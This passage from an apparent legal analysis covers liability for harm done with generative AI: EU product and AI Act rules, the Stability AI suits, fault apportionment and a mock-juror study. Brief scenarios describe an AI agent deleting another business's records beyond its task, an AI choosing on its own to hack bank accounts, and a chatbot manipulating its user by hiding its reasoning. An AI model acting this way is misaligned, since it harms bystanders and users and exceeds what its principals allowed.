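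The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, so a hosted chatbot and a downloaded model are both products. OpenAI's argument in *Raine* that ChatGPT is a service would do little to help it under the directive. However, the directive doesn't treat information, such as the content of e-books and media files, as a product. A developer could therefore argue that Anna received bad information. She could answer that the software behaved dangerously. The preamble supports her answer because it would hold a manufacturer liable when a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour causes harm.

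Olsen can't use the directive to recover damages for harm to her reputation. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or private data. Its preamble expressly excludes liability for a breach of privacy alone, so a woman in a deepfake would need evidence of illness.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Ben could be one, since he offers the assistant to his customers. He would escape liability if he proved that the defect was in a part his modification didn't affect. That defence makes sense for a car with new seats but is much harder to use for a neural network, because a little training can change weights throughout the model. Carl isn't a manufacturer if he only used the model himself, but his neighbour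 can sue him under ordinary national law.

Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. If the developer's risk assessment predicted that businesses like Ben's would fine-tune away the warnings, Ben's change may not be substantial, and he may not become a manufacturer. A developer that assessed the danger more carefully would then find it harder to argue that somebody else had taken over responsibility. A court could avoid this by reading "foreseen" to mean that the developer had planned for the change and made it safe, but the text doesn't require that reading.

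A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications that are still within its control. A host is therefore liable if an update makes its chatbot dangerous.

The responsibility of a downloadable model's developer depends on how courts read the definition of control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, and any developer can publish a new version of its weights. A literal reading would therefore leave the developer in control of copies it can't find. But under the preamble, a manufacturer would not be liable when the owner fails to install a security update. It seems more sensible to ask whether the developer can get an update to the copy that caused the harm.

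Control also includes authorising or consenting to somebody else's modification, even a substantial one. An open licence expressly permits people to modify the model. A victim could therefore argue that Ben's fine-tuning was within the developer's control, which would make the developer responsible for the defect and mean that Ben was not a manufacturer. The developer would reply that a general licence to everyone is not consent to any particular change. The preamble slightly supports the developer's position, because under it merely making it technically possible to add a component is not consent, but a licence also gives permission. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

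All this matters only if the directive covers the developer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository doesn't by itself bring it under the directive. If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

A large company that publishes weights free of charge is a harder case. The directive covers products supplied free in the course of a commercial activity, and a company may publish weights to sell cloud services or weaken a rival. The model would certainly be covered if the company charged for it, or if it demanded personal data for purposes other than the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Some "open" models have licences that restrict what people may do with them, so they may not count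 as free and open-source software.

### Modifiers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. It assigns most duties to the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) do.

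The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

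Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model will reach that threshold. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. If the developer trained its model on ten trillion tokens and Ben fine-tunes all its weights on ten million, he uses about a millionth of the original computing power. He would need more than three trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

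The computing-power threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should write technical documentation, but a poor way to identify who made a model dangerous, because weakening safeguards takes far less computing power than training a model. The threshold in the guidelines is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a modification that used little computing power as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk. The guidelines also don't bind the courts.

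Modifiers who cross the threshold have limited duties, mostly to document what they changed and what new data they used. If the original model had systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. For modifications below the threshold, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name.

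When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's service, the European Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified it. That supports treating the host as the modifier, even though the customer chose the training examples.

Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It also doesn't cover models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, but a model can still qualify if its licence includes a proportionate ban on dangerous uses.

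Separate rules apply to AI systems, the finished applications that people use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company may become a system's provider if its modification makes the system high-risk, for instance by adapting a general assistant to rank job applicants. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices.

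Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has banned companies from marketing systems without reasonable safety measures against child sexual abuse material and against sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A regulator can test whether a hosted service's measures work, but for a downloadable model it will have to decide whether measures that users can switch off are reasonable. If it decides they are not, few downloadable image generators could be sold in Europe, but if it always accepts them, the ban will do little about the people most likely to cause harm.

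The AI Act can still help victims indirectly. Under the new liability directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can try to disprove the defect.

### The lawsuits against Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known image models. The company has become the main test case for whether a developer that publishes its model's weights is responsible for what users generate.

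In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), English High Court judge Joanna Smith considered generated pictures that reproduced the watermarks of the photo agency Getty and its iStock brand. Stability argued that users had complete control over the model and its output. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith disagreed because Stability had trained the model, was responsible for its weights, and had written the code that users downloaded. She also found that Stability alone controlled whether the model would reproduce watermarks, because it had chosen training pictures in which they were visible.

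This ruling is an important answer to the claim that a developer gives up all responsibility by releasing a model's weights. As with the advice to Anna, the cause of the watermark was in the model before any user touched it. The ruling doesn't decide who is responsible after somebody has altered the model. Smith found trade mark infringement only in a few examples from early versions, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. For the earliest versions, her finding covered only pictures that people made through Stability's own online services.

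The user's intention could change the result. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* limits the ruling on control to users who keep to the model's terms of use, and Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge left room to hold users responsible if they deliberately seek infringing pictures. People who make sexual deepfakes intend the output, unlike nearly all users whose pictures come out with a watermark.

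An American class action against Stability and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) raises that harder problem. New plaintiffs joined the suit in July 2026, saying that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). The same complaint could have different results for the two companies. SpaceXAI hosts Grok and could have filtered the images as Grok made them. A claim against Stability over a privately run copy of its model would have to focus on what the company did before release, such as which pictures it used for training. If the person who made the images used an altered version, Stability could also rely on the rules about alteration.

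As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for harm that a user caused with a deliberately altered copy.

### Whether open developers should pay

Kretschmer and colleagues argue on economic grounds that liability should fall on whoever adapts or deploys an open model. They separate risks that arise regardless of who uses a system from risks that arise from someone's behaviour. Their example is a car park with software that reads number plates. If the country introduces a new plate design, the developer should update the software. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the loss should fall on the car park's operator, who is better placed to prevent it.

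Some writers class the adaptation of an open model as a risk from behaviour, and conclude that liability should lie "first and foremost" with the deployer who adapts it. They worry that heavy liability for developers would favour large companies, which can bear legal risks more easily, and discourage work in unfamiliar fields. They add that open communities have often quickly repaired faults in widely used software.

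The argument is persuasive in Ben's case, because he knew what his assistant was for and could have tested it. It doesn't excuse the developer in Anna's case, because she adapted nothing, and under the same framework the developer is responsible for flaws in the data that nobody's behaviour caused. The comparison with ordinary open-source software is also limited, because a community can publish a repair within hours, but a user who wants the dangerous version won't install it. The article is a theoretical proposal, and according to its notes, there is little evidence comparing the security of open and closed software.

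Kretschmer and colleagues propose that developers of continuously updated systems should escape liability only if they disclose enough about their inputs, a condition that supporters of open models tend to leave out. If it also applied to open models, publishing the weights would not satisfy it, because weights don't show which data the developer used.

The opposing argument holds the developer responsible for the decision to publish. A company chooses to release weights, and it can't reverse that choice if things go wrong. It knows that some people will remove the safeguards, that many of them will be anonymous, and that those it can identify may have no money. On this view, being powerless after release doesn't excuse the developer, because it gave up control knowing the risks.

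California's legislature accepted part of this argument in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent their models, and most fine-tuned copies, from causing catastrophic harm. Responsibility would have passed to someone who modified a model only if the fine-tuning was very expensive.

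The cart comparison is too simple because an open model, unlike a loose cart, has many benefits. If developers had to pay for all the harm anyone did with a copy, companies with assets to lose would stop publishing weights, while developers without assets, or beyond the reach of the courts, would keep publishing them. The doctor and the researcher would then depend on a few hosts.

The developer can also argue that withholding its model would have made no difference. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, and Carl could choose among many. If a similar model was already available, an injured neighbour will struggle to prove that this particular release caused the harm. The first company to release a model with a dangerous new ability can't make that argument. The short gap also weakens the case for strict rules that apply only to hosts, because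 people can soon get a comparable ability without a host's filters.

Exempting open developers would also create a bad incentive. A company with an unsafe model would have to pay for filters and answer for failures if it hosted the model, but could avoid both by releasing it for download. Courts can prevent this without making developers liable for all harm done by altered copies. They can require developers to take reasonable care when releasing a model, and judge that care by what the developer knew at the time. A company would have a good defence against a claim by Carl's neighbour if it had first run the model as a hosted service, watched how people misused it and tested how it behaved after fine-tuning, but not if it had skipped those steps and was the first to make a dangerous ability available.

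## How the loss is divided among company, user and victim

If neither Section 230 nor a misuse defence ends the case, a jury may decide that everyone involved was careless. Suppose a handyman asks a hosted chatbot how to repair a customer's gas heater, and the answer leaves out a safety check. The handyman ignores the chatbot's advice to call a licensed fitter, and the customer has taken the battery out of her carbon monoxide alarm. The fumes put her in hospital, and her loss comes to $100,000. The jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the handyman, as the user, 20 per cent to the company and 10 per cent to the customer. Depending on the state, she can collect between nothing and $90,000 from the company.

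### One loss under different rules

Under contributory negligence, a victim who was at all careless recovers nothing, so the customer bears the whole loss because of the missing battery. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for most accidents, the District of Columbia still have this rule. In *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), a young volunteer coach in Maryland hung from the crossbar of an unanchored soccer goal, which fell on his face. The jury found both him and the association negligent, so he recovered nothing, and the state's highest court declined to change the rule.

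The other states use comparative negligence, which subtracts the victim's share, so the customer can recover $90,000. California adopted a pure version in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), under which even a victim who is 90 per cent at fault recovers a tenth of the loss. Most states add a cut-off. Under a 50 per cent bar, a victim with 49 per cent of the fault recovers $51,000 and one with 50 per cent recovers nothing. Many states set the bar at 51 per cent instead, so a victim who is half at fault can still recover half the loss.

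Under several liability, the company owes the customer $20,000 of her $90,000 and the handyman owes $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect up to the full $90,000 from either. A company that pays it all can claim $70,000 back from the handyman, but it recovers that money only if he can pay.

Many states mix the two. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole recoverable sum only if its fault exceeds 50 per cent, so the company would owe $20,000. California makes careless defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and distress. If $60,000 of the customer's loss is economic, the company could owe $54,000 of that after her 10 per cent is deducted, plus $8,000, a fifth of the other $40,000, for a total of $62,000.

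Some states start with several liability but reallocate a share that nobody can collect. They usually do so in proportion to fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If the handyman is bankrupt, the company and the customer divide the whole loss according to their shares of fault, 20 and 10 per cent, so the company bears two thirds, about $66,667, and the customer one third. This can be hard on a victim. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, a California case from 1983, an injured driver who was 20 per cent at fault absorbed two thirds of an insolvent defendant's share because the remaining defendant was only 10 per cent at fault.

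| Rule | Company pays if the user can pay | Customer bears | Company pays if the user can't | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability with reallocation | $20,000 | $10,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $20,000, after recovering $70,000 from the user | $10,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |

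The three comparative rules lead to the same final division of the loss if the user can be found and can pay. The choice of rule matters because users often have no money or can't be found. In many states, a jury can assign fault to someone who isn't in court. A company with several liability, which pays only its own share, then has a strong reason to blame an anonymous user, who won't be there to dispute it.

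Companies object that joint and several liability makes a party with a fifth of the fault pay nine tenths of the loss. That is a fair complaint, but somebody has to bear the $70,000 that the handyman doesn't pay, and the customer was less at fault than the company. The company's mistake was also a cause of the whole injury. Reallocation seems the fairest of the three rules when the victim was careless too. When she wasn't, it gives the same result as joint and several liability.

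### When the user is the victim

Now suppose the handyman took the battery out of his own alarm and then repaired his own heater. His fault is roughly 80 per cent and the company's is still 20. He recovers $20,000 under pure comparative negligence and nothing in a state with a 50 or 51 per cent bar. Joint and several liability can't help him, because there is no other defendant. The chatbot made the same mistake in both cases, but the most the company could owe has dropped from $90,000 to $20,000.

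California's civil code makes people responsible for harm caused by their carelessness, except where the victim has "willfully or by want of ordinary care, brought the injury upon themselves", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises it. Since *Li*, the state's courts have read this exception as reducing the victim's damages rather than barring them.

In *Raine*, OpenAI pleaded comparative fault as well as misuse. If a California jury put some of the fault on Adam Raine, his parents would recover less, but they would not lose on that ground alone. In Florida, where Megan Garcia sued, a 2023 law bars most claimants who are more than half at fault from recovering damages. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes Character Technologies' motion to dismiss her case as implying that the user was responsible. If a jury had put most of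 the fault on her son, she could have lost her negligence claim altogether.

### Comparing a deliberate wrong with a careless one

Unlike the careless handyman, someone who makes a sexual deepfake acts deliberately. Courts disagree about whether a jury can compare deliberate wrongdoing with carelessness when dividing the loss.

Some courts let juries divide fault between a careless party and a violent one, and juries have divided it very differently. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in the car park of a California bar that had poor lighting and no guard. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim, and the appeals court held that the bar owed only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), an emergency operator gave low priority to a call from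 a woman whose former boyfriend had threatened her, and he killed her. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the city and 25 per cent on the killer, and Arizona's highest court let that stand.

In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a psychiatrist failed to restrain a patient, who then beat a nurse. Tennessee's highest court refused to compare the psychiatrist's fault with the patient's. The psychiatrist should have prevented this kind of attack, and the court thought his duty would mean little if he could shift most of the liability to the patient.

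Suppose a host carelessly leaves out an obvious filter, and a user makes a deepfake that causes $100,000 of distress. A jury puts 90 per cent of the fault on the user, who has no money. The host pays $10,000 under the *Weidenfeller* approach and the full $100,000 under the *Turner* approach. Distress is often most of a deepfake victim's loss, so California's rule on pain and distress could decide whether suing a host there is worthwhile.

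Courts are less lenient with users who cause harm deliberately. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant who does harm on purpose can't reduce his liability for distress by pointing to other people's carelessness. A user who makes deepfakes therefore can't reduce that liability by arguing that the filter was poor. A swindler also normally can't argue that the pensioner should have spotted the fake letter, although a company that was merely careless might be able to.

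### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Verdict forms don't list the chatbot, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't pay anyone. Some jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment, published in November 2026, to find out where people place that blame when they can't legally assign it to the AI system.

They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and trained them in a simplified version of negligence. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which gave 398 sets of answers. Every case involved a $100,000 loss, a victim, a user and the company that had built and run the AI system:

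- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice, using one AI tool and several ordinary programs, and shares recordings of her begging for help. A stranger uses one of them to trick her husband out of $100,000.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man passes on an AI diet, with its warning about kidney disease, and adds his own advice to fast. His friend, who has kidney disease, ignores the warning.
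- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book for feedback. The company trains its model on the upload, other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner gives an AI system a server password and tells it to fix a slow website. It deletes the records of another business, whose owner had never made a backup.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. They then learned that an AI can't bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

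Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) put some fault on the AI at least once. They did so in about a quarter of all answers, and more often in the manuscript case, where the company had helped to cause the harm (40 per cent), than in the diet case (10 per cent). One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

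Nguyen and colleagues used two measures to see who received the AI's share. They explain the measures with three participants who gave identical first answers about the manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the company takes over all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| If all three grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
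| First participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Under the absolute measure, the company should take over all the blame given to the AI, and any that goes to the victim or the user has "leaked". The first participant gave all of it to the company, so none leaked. In the second participant's answers, eight points leaked, two to the victim and six to the user. Under the proportional measure, blame leaks only if the victim or the user ends up with more than they would if everyone's share had grown at the same rate. None leaked from the second participant's answers on this measure, because they were the proportional shares, rounded. The third participant's answers leaked blame on both measures, and they lowered the company's share after the AI was removed. With $100,000 at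 stake, the third participant's answer would cost the novelist $15,000 more than the first participant's.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. It went to the victim alone in 23 of them, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. (Two participants had given the AI all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up.)

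The larger figure is less alarming than it looks because it counts people as leaking blame even if they kept the shares of the company, user and victim in exactly their original proportions. That counts as leaking only if a company should answer for whatever its AI does. There are good arguments for this principle. An employer answers for an employee's carelessness, and in *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021) a Pennsylvania court added a worker's 19 per cent to the employer's 45, which took the employer past the state's threshold for joint and several liability. But the experiment can't show that the principle is right. The 27 per cent is better evidence that some people shift blame onto users and victims, though it may include some noise, since every participant got the same instruction and nobody simply answered the question twice.

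Participants in the experiment divided the fault on a form that listed the AI, then had to remove the AI and revise their answer. Real jurors never do this, and participants might have divided the fault differently if the AI had never been an option.

Participants in the study mostly agreed on who deserved more blame, but the percentages they assigned were less precise. A party with a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm received at least as large a share in 84 per cent of comparisons. When two parties were equal on both counts, however, their shares came within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

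### Telling jurors what their answers will cost

Lawyers sometimes worry that jurors who know how fault affects damages will change their findings to avoid a result they dislike. Under contributory negligence, a sympathetic juror could reduce the victim's share of fault from 10 per cent to zero so that the victim can still recover damages. Under joint and several liability, the juror could assign 1 per cent to a blameless company so that somebody solvent has to pay.

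Among participants who learned a rule with a sharp threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which learned only the gradual rules, 3 of 131 answers crossed. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself. Together, they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by about 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6.

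The people who did cross a threshold seldom admitted why. One lowered a victim's share from 50 per cent to 49, just under the bar on recovery, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10 per cent to 51, exactly the threshold at which it must pay everything, assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though there was no such promise in the case.

This is reassuring about joint and several liability, because 88 per cent of the relevant answers had started with the company at zero, where a juror would be tempted to cheat. It is much weaker evidence about contributory negligence, because only 23 per cent of those answers had given the victim between 1 and 20 per cent, the range in which the researchers expected people to adjust their answers. Real verdicts also point the other way on cut-offs. A 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue found that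 juries in states with a 51 per cent bar were less likely to put a victim above half than juries in states without one. The states may differ in other respects, but the study has the advantage that its jurors were deciding about real people.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American legislatures apply joint and several liability whenever two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a single injury. Shifting blame from the machine to the user would then not reduce the victim's compensation, provided the company was also at fault. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for toxic spills. The researchers concede that the rule could burden small AI companies, and that it wouldn't help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim.

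The proposal is sensible for cases like the gas heater, though only weakly connected to the leakage that is meant to justify it. The strongest reason for it is that users often can't pay, which would be true even if no juror had ever blamed a machine. The proposal could also make a careless user who owns a house pay a bankrupt start-up's share. It covers only unintentional harm, so it would not settle the disagreement between *Weidenfeller* and *Turner*.

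The sample also calls for some caution. Participants needed a university degree and a record of at least 100 earlier Prolific studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey dropped out. Those who stayed read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, without hearing from witnesses or lawyers. In the kidnapping case they couldn't blame the swindler, the only deliberate wrongdoer, because he wasn't on the list. A real jury in many states could have assigned him most of the fault.

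### Other experiments on users and makers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that ordinary people blame the user more, and the AI less, when the harmful idea came from the user. They asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only told it to make money and the AI chose the hacking, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The Munich judges reasoned similarly when they asked who had supplied the damaging part.

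Another version added a developer who had either ignored a worrying security test or skipped testing. This lowered the blame on the user, especially when the user's request was innocent, but hardly changed the blame on the AI. The result suggests that a user's lawyer should want the company to be a party to the case. However, raters scored each party separately, so they didn't have to take blame from one party to give it to another, as a jury must.

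The law may follow the same intuition for AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a single prompt can lead an agent to make hundreds of decisions, and that in English law a user is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can expect it to write one, but the restaurant owner who asked for a faster website had less reason to expect the loss of a neighbour's records.

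Fine-tuning may matter less to the public than to lawyers. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, in which some users had a model personalised on their own earlier writing. These users generally got more credit for good output than users of a standard model, but not significantly more blame for harmful output, with a partial exception in China. Training a model on lies about Marta Olsen is much worse than personalising it on one's own writing, so the result is only weak evidence that a user who did so would escape extra blame.

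Studies of what people pay attention to in chatbots are smaller and messier. In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a chatbot manipulated its user by hiding its reasoning, and 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that users of Character.AI blamed the platform, themselves or the person who had created the character. Dividing responsibility among only the company, user and victim can easily overlook the character's creator.

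*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people who see a mind in AI blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link of this kind among their mock jurors. People may also answer differently when asked about money. In a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

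### Statutes that divide the fault

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to users as well as companies. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they may offer evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". In the heater case, the company could still argue that the handyman was at fault.

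The Senate added the clause on comparative fault late, in September 2025. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would keep out evidence about other people's mistakes. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) still records TechNet's objection that the law risked creating strict liability. The text doesn't support that objection, because a victim must still prove everything she had to prove before.

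According to the same analysis, no court had tested the forbidden defence. In the nearest case, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. AB 316 therefore settles the fairly easy question of whether a defendant can blame the AI. Like the second phase of the mock-juror experiment, it leaves open the harder question of who should take over the AI's share.

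Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If software materially influences such a decision and someone sues for unlawful discrimination, the court must divide responsibility between the software's developer and the business that used it according to their relative fault. The law creates no new joint and several liability, and it doesn't let either of them assign a share to the claimant unless existing law already did.

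Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of a biased ranking. If the developer sold the software for ranking applicants, both the developer and the employer may owe her money. If it sold the software for planning shifts and the employer used it to reject people, the developer owes nothing under this section of Colorado's law. The developer's liability depends on the purpose it chose for the software, whereas in ordinary product law it depends on which uses were foreseeable. This favors developers, who can often foresee uses that they never advertised. However, Colorado also voids contracts that make one business pay for another's discrimination. A developer can still rely on such a contract if it documented the software properly and the employer used the software for something else.

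The law will rarely apply to an ordinary chatbot, because it excludes any chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for such decisions, as long as the chatbot's use policy forbids them. It would not help Olsen or the customer with the heater.

In European Union law, the effect of the user's fault depends on who gets hurt. Under Article 13 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new law on defective products, a company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If the chatbot was a defective product, its manufacturer would therefore owe the customer the handyman's 70 per cent as well as its own 20. The same article lets a court reduce or refuse compensation for the injured person's own fault, so it could deduct something for the missing battery. If the handyman poisons himself, all of his carelessness counts against his own claim.

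The company can't contract out of what it owes the injured person, though national law may let it recover money from the handyman afterwards. Two manufacturers liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. These rules apply only if the product was defective.

### Proving who supplied what

All these percentages depend on evidence about the conversation. If the customer's lawyer has only the chatbot's final answer, she can't tell whether the handyman asked an honest question or spent an hour arguing the model out of its warnings. A useful log would contain:

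- every message and file from the user, with times, and the account they came from
- the host's standing instructions, any web pages it added and any stored memories
- the version of the model, its settings and whatever the filters did
- every answer, including the refusals.

The host usually holds the complete record of the exchange. The user may have the chat history, but not the standing instructions or the filter results, and a screenshot can leave out whatever came before. If a business built its app on someone else's model, the business and the host may each hold part of the record. A victim who never used the service has none of it and may not know who typed the prompt.

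A host's records can help either side, since they may show that the user lied to get around a refusal or that the system detected the danger and continued. Law firms now tell clients to keep better records for this reason. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* argues that documentation matters more now that AB 316 has left companies to rely on defenses based on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

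Hosts don't keep all their records forever, and users have good reasons to want some deleted. But a thirty-day storage period is little use to someone who discovers a deepfake after a year. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and they sometimes order it to keep more. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would normally have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted the evidence. The order covered the private conversations of millions of people uninvolved in the case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

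The European directive puts pressure on the company without requiring it to store every chat. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the company fails to produce relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The company can also demand evidence from the claimant, which matters when the claimant is the user and has the only copy of a conversation. Colorado requires developers and the businesses using their software to keep compliance records for at least three years. Its law mentions version numbers and change logs, which would help show which system made a decision but don't record what anybody typed.

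When a model runs on the user's own computer, there may be no log. Some programs save conversations, but the user can delete or edit them. The developer can't tell from a copy of the answer whether somebody had altered the model's weights. The victim has to identify the user first, and if the user won't cooperate, she may need a court order to examine the computer.

Downloadable models are useful as evidence because experts for either side can test them, provided the developer's original weights are still available. An expert can run the same prompt a thousand times through the original and then through the user's altered copy. If the original almost never leaves out the safety check and the user's version nearly always does, the alteration probably mattered. An outsider can't run this test on a hosted model that the company has retired. Even with the original weights, the test needs the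 exact prompt, the standing instructions and the settings, and a rare answer may not appear again, as Riehl and Walters found with ChatGPT.

Missing evidence hurts whoever has to prove the point. The victim must show that the company was at fault or its product defective, and that the fault or defect contributed to her injury. A company that wants to put 70 per cent of the fault on the user generally has to prove what the user did wrong. If the handyman ran the model on his own laptop and has thrown it away, the customer may be unable to prove that a chatbot was involved, and would then have only the handyman to sue.
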